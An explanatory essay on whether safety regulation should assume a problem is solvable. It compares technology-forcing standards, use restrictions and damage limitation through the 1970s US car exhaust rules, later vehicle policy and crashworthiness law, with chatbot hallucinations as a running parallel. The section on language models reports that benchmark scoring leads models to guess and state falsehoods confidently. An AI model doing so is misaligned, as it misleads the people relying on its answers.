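# Should regulation assume that a safety problem can be solved?

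## Two regulatory strategies and what each assumes

Most safety rules require manufacturers to use a remedy that already exists. Regulation is harder when a product causes harm and nobody yet knows how to prevent it. A regulator can then set a limit that no product on sale can meet, set a deadline, and leave industry to work out how to comply. Or it can treat the problem as permanent and restrict where people use the product or how much of it they use. Either way, the regulator has to predict whether engineers will find a remedy.

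Car exhaust is the classic case. In 1970 the US Congress required new cars to emit 90% less of three pollutants by the middle of the decade. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Research Council, 2006) recounts that it was not clear at the time how carmakers would do this. Congress could instead have assumed that petrol engines would always have dirty exhaust, and kept cars out of city centres.

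Regulators face the same choice with chatbots. In 2023 a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief. The brief cited more than six court cases that did not exist, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (April 2024). A regulator who expects engineers to fix such errors could set a maximum error rate and a deadline for meeting it, while one who does not could ban lawyers from filing anything a chatbot has written.

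### What a language model is, and what a hallucination is

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. In pretraining, the model learns which words are likely to follow which. In post-training, developers adjust it further, often to reduce its errors. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If it hasn't learned the date, it may still give one. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

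Instead of giving a wrong answer, a model can abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the scarcity of abstentions partly on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess.

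### Forcing a fix, restricting use, limiting the damage

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the regulator sets it, with a deadline meant to make industry develop technology that can. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term in roughly this sense. The National Research Council's narrower definition requires that the technology has already worked in an experiment or a pilot but is not yet widely sold. A regulator setting a standard of this narrower kind assumes that engineers can scale up a technology that has worked at small scale, while the broader definition also includes standards that may depend on a new discovery.

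The regulator can set a performance level and leave the method open, or it can specify an immature technology that experts expect to succeed. Either way, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, the regulator has to know the technology well and judge how inventive the industry is. A misjudgement can leave the public with a needlessly expensive device, or with none that meets the goal. The strategy thus assumes that industry can find a solution by the deadline at an acceptable cost, and that it would find one later, or never, without regulatory pressure.

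A technology-forcing standard that industry cannot meet becomes a ban, unless the law contains a safety valve, meaning a provision that lets the regulator suspend or relax the standard under stated conditions. The US Supreme Court acknowledged this risk in Union Electric v. EPA, a 1976 case about sulfur dioxide from power stations. Justice Marshall wrote that a state may choose to force technology "or lose a certain industry if attainment is not possible". The law in that case had several safety valves, including a two-year extension for plants that could not technically comply.

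Regulators can also wait until a solution exists before requiring it. In the 1950s, Los Angeles County supervisor Kenneth Hahn wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him the rule would be void until someone had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market. This approach protects industry from impossible demands, but a carmaker that never perfected a device would never have had to fit one.

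A use restriction limits who may use a product, where, or how much, without changing the product's failure rate. European chemicals law has a well-developed system of restrictions under a regulation called REACH. It defines a restriction as any condition on making, using or selling a substance, up to outright prohibition (quoted in the Swiss Notification Authority for Chemicals' *REACH Restriction*, 2024). This definition is somewhat wider than the one used here, because a condition on manufacture can change the product itself. A restriction can also treat classes of users differently. Belgium's health ministry, FPS Public Health, gives the example of a ban on consumer articles that still lets professionals buy, possibly with protective equipment. An equivalent rule for chatbots would let trained lawyers use them for legal research but bar the chatbots from giving legal advice to the public.

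Restriction assumes that the failure rate will not fall far enough or soon enough to make waiting for a fix tolerable. If that assumption is too pessimistic, users go without a useful product after the problem is solved, until the rule is lifted.

Damage limitation means assuming that a failure will happen and designing to reduce the harm it does. An airbag, for example, makes a collision less injurious but doesn't prevent it. For chatbots, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposed in Scientific American that developers pair models with "verifiers", either people or other programs that check the output. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which takes the Canadian bank CIBC as its case, also assumes that nobody can eliminate hallucinations completely, and sets out ways for a bank to manage them.

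This third strategy doesn't require progress on preventing the failure itself, but it does require a protective device that works, and that device may not exist yet either. In 1969, US regulators proposed making airbags compulsory when carmakers were not yet selling cars with them. Gerard and Lave count that mandate as technology forcing, and airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

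### Where each strategy acts on the harm

A simple identity shows what the strategies have in common:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures not caught × loss per failure

Road-safety research has long used a shorter version. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, Nilsson (2004) calculates the expected number of injured people by multiplying the amount of traffic by the number of accidents per unit of traffic and the number of people injured per accident. He recommends sorting safety measures by the factor they change, because the number of deaths or injuries alone doesn't show which measure would work best.

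If a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers and 10% are wrong, it makes 100,000 errors. If users catch half of them and each uncaught error costs $100, the remaining 50,000 cause a loss of $5 million. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, and then two together.

| Case | Answers | Error rate | Share not caught | Loss per uncaught error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% | $100 | $5,000,000 |
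| Fewer errors | 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% | $100 | $500,000 |
| Fewer uses | 100,000 | 10% | 50% | $100 | $500,000 |
| Better checking | 1,000,000 | 10% | 5% | $100 | $500,000 |
| Fewer errors, ten times the use | 10,000,000 | 1% | 50% | $100 | $5,000,000 |

Three of the changes reduce the harm to the same $500,000, but they affect users differently. Cutting use to 100,000 answers takes away 900,000 answers, 810,000 of which were correct. Better checking keeps every answer available and saves $4.5 million, or $4.50 an answer, so it is worthwhile only if the extra checking costs less than that.

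Developers can lower a model's error rate by improving its knowledge, which takes nothing away from users, or by making it abstain more often, which can also lose them right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never abstained and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Its users lost two right answers per hundred questions but were spared 49 wrong ones, which is an improvement in most settings. However, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a rule that limited only errors would permit it even though it answers nothing.

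The last row of the table shows a weakness of any standard that limits failures per use: a tenfold rise in use cancels a tenfold fall in the error rate. With cars, increased use offset only part of the improvement. New cars are roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models for common pollutants, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. But the standards apply to each mile, and Legal Planet's *Cars, Smog, and EPA* reports that miles driven have grown about threefold since 1970. If every car on the road were as clean as a new one, total emissions would be about 3% of the 1970 level instead of 1%. If emissions per mile had fallen only tenfold, the same growth in driving would have left total emissions at 30% of the 1970 level instead of 10%.

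An average can also hide where the harm is concentrated. Suppose that an uncaught error costs $910 in 100,000 of the million answers, perhaps those on medicine or law, and $10 in the other 900,000. The average is still $100 and the total still $5 million. A restriction that removes only the 100,000 costly uses reduces the harm to $450,000 and leaves users with 90% of their answers. Much of the case for use restrictions therefore depends on whether a regulator can identify the costly uses.

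The share of failures not caught is the factor people are most tempted to guess. ISO 26262, an industry standard for car electronics, includes a similar quantity called controllability, the chance that the driver or someone nearby avoids the harm in time. A comparison of safety standards for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on a tightly curved exit ramp. The radar may stop detecting the car in front, and a severe crash may follow. But the hazard is not classed as safety-critical, because the situation is uncommon and the method assumes that drivers will easily take over. The comparison found it unclear what evidence supported that assumption, and described relying on severity alone as the most conservative option when valid data are missing. For the chatbot, the cautious assumption would be that users catch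 no failures, which doubles the starting estimate to $10 million.

### Five meanings of "cannot be solved"

The choice between the strategies often depends on a claim that the problem "cannot be solved", but people use those words to mean different things. OpenAI's article rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. A model can fall short of perfect accuracy without stating a falsehood if it abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, a German news report on the research, carried the headline "Hallucinations apparently unavoidable".

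A problem is insoluble in the strictest sense when a solution is logically impossible. Mathematicians have offered proofs that any language model must err on some questions. Such a proof applies to every future system of the kind it defines, but only for the requirement it defines. A proof that the error rate cannot be zero over all conceivable questions rules out a zero-error standard, but the rate on ordinary questions could still be 10% or one in a million.

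A failure may also be a fixed property of a substance or design. Lead is poisonous whatever engine burns it, so the United States phased it out of petrol and finally banned it. American tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, has a category for "unavoidably unsafe products", and LSU Law's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* reproduces the text. The example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often did serious damage, but doctors were right to use it because the disease was fatal. The text describes such products as incapable of being made safe "in the present state of human knowledge", which leaves open the possibility that a later vaccine might be safe.

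Some claims of impossibility apply to only one architecture. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucination is intrinsic to the transformer, the type of neural network commonly used for language models, because it continues a text without access to the world the text describes. If that is right, a different design might avoid the problem, and a performance standard would leave developers free to look for one. Kalai and colleagues' analysis does not depend on the transformer, so if they are right, we should expect a new architecture trained and tested in the old way to make the same kind of error. They would change how models are scored instead.

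"Cannot" may mean "too expensive". Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free training text would make no errors, but building it would take a prohibitive amount of data. In regulation, a standard is feasible if industry can meet it by the deadline at a cost the law accepts, which leaves much room for dispute over what cost is acceptable. An article on coal emissions in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, noted that equipment suited to large modern plants may make no economic sense in small or old ones. What counts as too expensive also depends on priorities. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but were putting speed and scale first.

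The remaining possibility is that nobody has solved the problem yet, which is hard for an outsider to tell apart from the other four. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered a professor's question about hallucinations with optimism during a visit to India that year. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* quotes the linguist Emily Bender taking the opposite view: "This isn't fixable." Both were looking at the same chatbots, all of which made things up. Likewise, a regulator in 1970 could see that carmakers had no proven way to meet the new exhaust limits, but could not tell from that alone whether they would have one in five years.

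## Technology-forcing standards: the 1970 limits on car exhaust

Until 1970, US federal law let regulators set only exhaust limits that existing technology could meet, and the technology improved slowly. In 1967 the health secretary, whose department then set the limits, told senators that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court on the limits that followed, describes both episodes as background to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie, the amendments' chief sponsor, warned that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

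### What the standard required

Congress required 1975 models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, which are largely unburnt fuel, than the limits for 1970 models allowed. In June 1971 EPA set the resulting limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Nitrogen oxides, which form when combustion is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, had to fall 90% below 1971 levels by 1976, to 0.4 grams per mile.

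Cars built in 1970 already had some controls, so the limits were tighter than the percentage suggests. A car with no controls emitted 8.7 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, 21 times the new limit, according to the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a hearing record that reprints EPA's later ruling on the deadline.

A limit in grams per mile means little without a test, and the Act told EPA to prescribe one. Carmakers had to put prototypes through a standard driving test before production and show that the cars would still comply after 50,000 miles, which the law treated as a car's useful life. The durability rule mattered because pollution controls deteriorate, so a car that passed easily when new could fail two years later.

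A carmaker could not sell a model until EPA had certified that it met the limits, so a company whose models all failed would have had no new cars to sell. In theory EPA could have shut down the industry, on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The D.C. Circuit judges thought no administrator would ever use this power, and Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act first.

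The Act also contained a safety valve. A carmaker could apply for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits, which EPA could grant only if all of these conditions held:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
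- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

EPA had 60 days to decide on an application. It could not grant a second year, so any further delay needed a new law.

### How a catalytic converter cleans exhaust

By 1972 EPA had concluded that the most effective remedy was the catalytic converter, a canister that treats exhaust after it leaves the engine. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. In the first converters, according to the National Research Council, exhaust passed over a bed containing small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium. There, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide reacted with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Engineers call this an oxidation catalyst, or a two-way catalyst because it treats two pollutants. It does little to reduce nitrogen oxides, which carmakers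 cut by feeding some exhaust back into the engine to lower the peak temperature of combustion.

Nitrogen oxides are harder to treat in the same canister because the catalyst has to take oxygen away from them. A three-way catalyst does this by using one pollutant to clean up another. In one of its reactions, carbon monoxide takes the oxygen from nitric oxide:

2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂

If the exhaust contains too much oxygen, the carbon monoxide reacts with the oxygen instead of the nitric oxide, which stays in the exhaust. If it contains too little, some of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons get through. The engine therefore has to run very close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust measures how far the mixture is off, and an onboard computer corrects the fuel supply. So the three-way catalyst became practical only once electronic controls,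 as well as the right chemistry, were available.

Both types also needed unleaded petrol. Refiners added a lead compound to raise the octane rating, and its residues after burning made catalysts less effective. The limit on cars therefore depended on a second rule for another industry. In December 1972 EPA issued a regulation to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Unleaded petrol picks up lead on its way from the refinery, and oil companies disagreed about how low they could keep the level. Amoco said that even a maximum of 0.07 grams would give actual levels of 0.02 to 0.03, while Texaco doubted that it could get petrol to filling stations with less than 0.07.

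### The dispute over whether the technology was available

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, soon followed by International Harvester, which made light trucks, and by Ford, Chrysler and General Motors. EPA collected results from 500 test vehicles, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and other control devices. Only one car had met both limits, and none had been driven for 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences had reported that January that the necessary technology "is not available at this time", but it thought the larger companies might still succeed if they could replace worn catalysts, average the emissions of their production cars and count on petrol with little lead.

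EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five applications in May. The burden was on the companies to establish that the technology was unavailable, and he reasoned that they had not done so if he could predict from their own data that they would comply. His staff used a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

They started at 4,000 miles because an engine is broken in by then and its emissions are fairly stable. They adjusted the figures for lead in the petrol, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalyst.

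The answer depended heavily on the deterioration factor. The Academy had used 2.5, which meant that emissions would rise to two and a half times their early level. For Ford's cars, EPA calculated a hydrocarbon factor of 0.80, which meant that emissions would fall as the cars aged. To stay within the limit of 0.41 grams at 50,000 miles, a car could emit no more than 0.16 grams at 4,000 miles under the Academy's factor, but up to 0.51 grams under EPA's. A car that was over the limit at 4,000 miles could therefore still count as evidence of future compliance under EPA's factor.

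The choice of factor determined whether the Chrysler car that EPA relied on would pass. The car emitted 0.27 grams at 4,000 miles. Multiplying by EPA's factor for that car, 0.67, gives 0.18 grams at 50,000 miles, which is well under the limit, but the Academy's factor gives 0.68 grams, which is clearly over it. EPA had also left out some of the car's measurements because it attributed them to engine faults unrelated to the catalyst, but the court pointed out that cars on the road would have engine faults too.

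General Motors had tested so few of the preferred catalysts that EPA instead multiplied the emissions of GM cars without converters by the efficiency of converters that carmakers had tested mainly on Fords. The prediction for the three largest carmakers rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. EPA gave no margin of error, although the Academy had estimated the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20% to 30% either way.

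In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent EPA's refusal to delay the standards back to the agency. The carmakers, General Motors most of all, had argued that technology was "available" only if it existed when they applied for the delay. The court rejected this and accepted that EPA could rely on prediction, because engineers could keep improving a system during the two years before production. But it added that "one must distinguish between prediction and prophecy". Once the companies had produced tests showing that they could not comply, EPA had to explain the assumptions behind any contrary forecast and show that its method was reliable. In deciding how much proof to require, the court also considered that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

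Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result, but he did not think judges knew enough to assess deterioration factors. He would have required EPA to let the companies challenge its method before making its decision. The objection is reasonable because EPA published the technical details more than two months after its decision, when the companies could contest them only in court.

The judges also worried that relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that had taken the deadline most seriously. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed to meet the limits in 1974 and EPA then relaxed them for everyone, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'.

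### A suspension, with California as the trial run

The court did not grant the suspension, because EPA had not yet ruled on the public interest or on the companies' good faith. It gave the agency 60 days to decide. By the time EPA held new hearings in March 1973, the evidence had improved. Six cars from General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, at the end of which three met the limits and two came close. Ruckelshaus now judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass, and that catalysts would "probably" enable the industry to pass the certification tests. The Academy expected the 1975 system to cost about $160 more per car than the 1973 one.

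By then, Ruckelshaus's concern was manufacturing. Carmakers expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and neither they nor the catalyst makers had significant experience mass-producing these devices. The carmakers had an obvious interest in saying so, and Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted their warnings if they had been the only ones giving them. But two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, warned of the same problems even though they stood to gain from a nationwide requirement.

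On 11 April 1973 he suspended the 1975 limits and set interim ones. In California, which accounted for about 10% of US car sales according to the U.S. Senate record, the interim limits were strict enough to require a catalyst on every new passenger car. He thought carmakers could meet the interim limits in other states without catalysts on most models. This would give the industry a year to learn how to mass-produce catalysts, and a production failure would affect only California.

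Carmakers went further than this. No new car had a catalyst in the 1974 model year. In 1975, 81% had an oxidation catalyst, according to the National Research Council. One likely reason is that the earlier controls changed how the engine burned fuel, which made cars less economical and less pleasant to drive. A catalyst acts after combustion, so engineers had more freedom to tune the engine.

The full limits took much longer. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that in 1977 Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides to 1981. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The relaxed limit was still strict enough to change the equipment in new cars. The share with a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both rose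 from about 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981.

The table gives the limits in grams per mile. The figures for uncontrolled cars and for 1974 and 1975 come from the U.S. Senate record, and those for 1981 from Lee and colleagues.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limits | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limits, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
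| 1975 interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 national limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Original target and date | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |

In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, from 1.0 grams to the original limit of 0.4. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit six years late and the nitrogen oxide limit eighteen years late.

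Carmakers did not meet the standard on schedule for any of the three pollutants, but the interim limits of 1975 cut the permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide roughly in half in a single year. The episode also disproved the belief, held in 1973 by many experts inside and outside the industry, that nobody could control air pollution effectively until carmakers replaced the piston engine, which these experts regarded as inherently dirty. Ruckelshaus found that rotary, stratified-charge and light diesel engines could already meet the 1975 limits, but carmakers could not have switched production in time. Because Congress had not prescribed a method, they could keep the conventional engine and clean its exhaust.

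### Did the standard cause the inventions?

Carmakers might have developed catalysts later without the limits. To test whether the limits stimulated invention, Lee and colleagues collected US patents on car emission control that companies had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They searched by seven keywords and by patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, which left 2,098. They dated each patent by its application date because the patent office takes longer to grant some patents than others.

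They measured the strictness of regulation by government estimates of what the control equipment cost per car. They then used a regression for count data, with a separate estimate for each of seven periods, to test whether companies patented more after this cost rose. They tried both the previous year's cost and the average of the previous three years, and controlled for the total number of car patents in case companies were patenting more of everything.

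Patenting rose sharply in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 patents a year until it rose again in the late 1980s. Higher costs went with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two laws that demanded large cuts in emissions. The link was stronger in the earlier period, when the required cut was larger, and it held for both carmakers and their suppliers. In 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the limits, the link was weakly negative.

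This fits the idea that companies invent when a strict limit is approaching and ease off when the government postpones it, but it is weaker as proof of cause. Every company selling cars in the United States faced the same limits, so the study has no unregulated group for comparison. Lee and colleagues also assumed that equipment costs were constant from 1970 to 1972, which leaves little variation in cost to explain the patents of those years. Patents also differ greatly in value, so counting them does not measure how much cleaner the cars became.

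The same study bears on a larger dispute in economics. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed regulation can prompt innovations that pay back the cost of complying, because companies normally overlook ways to use resources more efficiently. They added that companies in a country with strict rules gain a head start over foreign rivals. Their argument, now known as the Porter hypothesis, seemed consistent with research by Adam Jaffe and others, who had found little sign that environmental rules made American manufacturers less competitive.

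Critics replied that compliance costs far exceed any savings from innovation. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney had another explanation for the lack of visible damage: compliance was a small part of companies' total costs, and rules in other major countries were not much weaker. In 1993, Nicholas Ashford and colleagues had warned that a very strict standard can also discourage invention, because a company may hesitate to invest in one design if a competitor's may win. Carmakers did take this risk in the 1970s. Honda and Chrysler introduced new types of engine, while Ford and General Motors developed converters with fundamentally different designs.

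Lee and colleagues claim support only for a "narrow" version of the Porter hypothesis, that some kinds of regulation stimulate innovation. US companies' patenting rose with regulatory cost even after allowing for patenting by foreign companies, but only in 1970–73. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had diverted money from other research, and their results do not show that the innovations paid for themselves. EPA estimated in 1990 that a 90% cut in exhaust emissions had added about $746 to the cost of a car.

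Technology forcing requires only the narrow version to be true. Cleaner air can be worth $746 a car to the public even if carmakers never recover any of that money. The stronger version matters mainly to a regulator trying to persuade an industry that the rules will benefit it.

### When no fix arrives

Catalysts were close to ready when the carmakers went to court, but the St Louis electricity company Union Electric said that it had no such technology in prospect. The 1970 amendments also required states to bring air pollution below national health limits within three years, by restricting emissions and, if necessary, driving. Missouri's plan limited sulfur dioxide from three of the company's coal-fired power stations. Union Electric obtained one-year exemptions from the state and then argued that it could not comply at all. It said that low-sulfur coal had become too scarce and expensive,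 that nobody had devised reliable equipment for removing sulfur dioxide, and that the unreliable equipment on sale would cost more than $500 million.

In *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that EPA had no power to reject a state's plan as infeasible, and that the company could not use infeasibility to overturn EPA's approval. The Court did not decide whether the company's claims of infeasibility were true. In a footnote, it explained that in a literal sense no plan is infeasible, "since offending sources always have the option of shutting down". The Senate committee behind the 1970 law had likewise written that existing polluters should meet the standard "or be closed down".

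Justice Lewis Powell agreed that this was the law but doubted anyone would carry it out. Cutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the sulfur dioxide did, and he supposed the government would find some basis for keeping the plants running. The D.C. Circuit had made the same prediction about the car industry three years earlier.

If Powell was right, the largest and most essential companies have the least to fear from a forcing standard. Companies invest in a remedy to stay in business, but these companies can tell when closing them would do more harm than a government would accept. The D.C. Circuit saw a limited safety valve as part of the answer, because a regulator can enforce a strict rule more firmly when the law gives a fair way out to companies that have tried and failed. Companies are also more likely to believe that a regulator will impose a one-year delay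 with conditions than that it will close General Motors.

A forcing standard can also push some products off the market without closing an industry. International Harvester said that the 1975 limits would end its production of light trucks and multi-purpose vehicles, which needed more powerful engines to haul heavy loads. EPA did not dispute this, but it refused to suspend the limits because the large carmakers could meet the basic demand for new cars. The D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars, so EPA could not apply them to light trucks. For passenger cars, the judges would accept fewer models and a narrower choice of engines, as long as people who wanted a new car could generally buy one.

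### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board tried technology forcing on a harder problem. It required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers offered for sale in the state be emission-free in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. Lee and colleagues compare the mandate with the catalyst rules, but note that an emission-free car needs a fundamentally different drivetrain, which makes much of a carmaker's existing expertise obsolete.

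The mandate's feasibility also depended on customers choosing a different kind of car, whereas a converter added a modest amount to the price of a car they already wanted. In the laboratory, the target was easier than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, because a carmaker in 1990 could build a car with no exhaust. But it could not build a battery car with the range and price that 2% of buyers would accept.

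In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 because batteries were not ready. It kept the 10% requirement for 2003 but later let carmakers meet much of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Battery cars did not reach 10% of California's new-car sales until the early 2020s, nearly two decades after the 2003 deadline.

The board was therefore right that the technology was possible but badly wrong about when it would be ready. It is hard to say how much the mandate contributed to the eventual success. The mandate kept some carmakers working on electric cars and later gave Tesla valuable credits to sell to competitors. But the lithium-ion batteries that made the cars practical came first from the electronics industry, which had its own reasons to improve them.

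### US vehicle standards in late 2026

California can set its own vehicle limits only if EPA grants a waiver from federal law. The state later adopted much stronger quotas for electric cars, which would end sales of new petrol cars in 2035. Shepardson's *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (2026) reports that in 2025 Congress withdrew the state's authority to enforce them, after lobbying by Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers. California has challenged this in court, and the case was pending in September 2026. Meanwhile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)*, the state is enforcing its older limits on smog-forming pollution and greenhouse gases but no quota for electric cars.

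EPA also tried to send Congress four other waivers, one from 2009, so that the Senate could repeal them by a simple majority. On 2 September 2026, federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt with a preliminary injunction. The federal government had sued California's air regulator in June.

EPA has repealed every federal limit on greenhouse gases from vehicles. It announced the repeal on 12 February 2026, together with the withdrawal of its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare. The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle limits in response to climate change, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026). A coalition including Massachusetts and California asked a federal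 court to review the withdrawal, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

The repeal did not cover the pollutants that Congress targeted in 1970, but EPA wants to postpone Tier 4, the next round of limits on conventional pollutants. In May 2026, *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (EPA, 2026) proposed moving their start from model year 2027 to 2029. Here the agency did argue from feasibility, calling the existing standards "unattainable" when it announced the proposal (EPA, 2026). The proposal would give carmakers two extra years, whereas Ruckelshaus could allow them only one in 1973.

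## Car safety rules that accept the crash and reduce the injury

When the US government began regulating car safety in 1966, regulators assumed that drivers would go on making mistakes, and they concentrated on what happens to people inside the car in a crash. By contrast, when Congress set the exhaust limits four years later, it assumed that engineers could remove most of the pollution.

### From the driver's mistake to the driver's injury

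For the first half of the twentieth century, most people who worked on road safety tried to change drivers. Traffic police, driving teachers and the National Safety Council campaigned for careful driving, stricter enforcement and better roads. They generally believed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers had already made cars as safe as they could, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005). In 1936 a conference appointed by President Roosevelt disagreed, reporting that engineering would protect drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement would. It called on carmakers to improve their designs voluntarily, but they did not.

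Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who repaired faces that had hit dashboards, put seat belts in his own car and designed a padded dashboard. In the 1950s researchers showed that most deaths and serious injuries happened when a crash threw people against the inside of the car or out of it. A driver might be entirely to blame for hitting a tree and still die only because of the shape of the steering column.

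Later figures support this change of focus. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, cite a survey for Congress that attributed about 95% of accidents to driver error or road conditions and 2.4% to vehicle failure. Regulators could therefore prevent few crashes by correcting faulty cars, but they could reduce the injuries in nearly all crashes by changing car interiors.

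Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. It empowered a new federal agency, which later became NHTSA, to set safety standards for all new cars, as long as the standards were "practicable" and "objective". The Act covered the prevention of both crashes and injuries, but most of the benefit has come from reducing injuries when crashes happen. NHTSA estimated that safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Equipment that protects people during a crash, such as belts, airbags and stronger door latches, accounted for 561,460 (92%) of those lives, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

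### The crashworthiness doctrine

Judges took up the same idea in a case about a steering column. In February 1964 Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a borrowed Chevrolet Corvair. The car's steering shaft ran in one solid piece from 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver, and the impact drove it back into his head. Larsen said that he would have been hurt less in a better-designed car, not that the design had caused the collision.

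General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car that was safe to collide in. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case. In 1966 another federal appeals court had ruled for the company in a similar case. That court held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them, and that only a legislature should require carmakers to protect people in a collision.

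In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal of a suit against the carmaker. The judges agreed that a carmaker need not build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". But they called collisions "statistically inevitable", citing an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time involved in an accident that injured or killed someone. A manufacturer that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. To decide what is reasonable, a court weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of the precautions that would avoid it, given the state of the art.

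The manufacturer pays only for the harm that its design added:

added harm = harm suffered − harm the same crash would have caused in a reasonably designed car

If a driver's injuries cost $500,000 and would have cost $50,000 in a car with a safer steering column, the manufacturer owes $450,000. General Motors objected that nobody could reliably work out what the injuries would have cost in the safer car. The judges answered that juries already made similar calculations, for example when they divided damages between two people who were both at fault.

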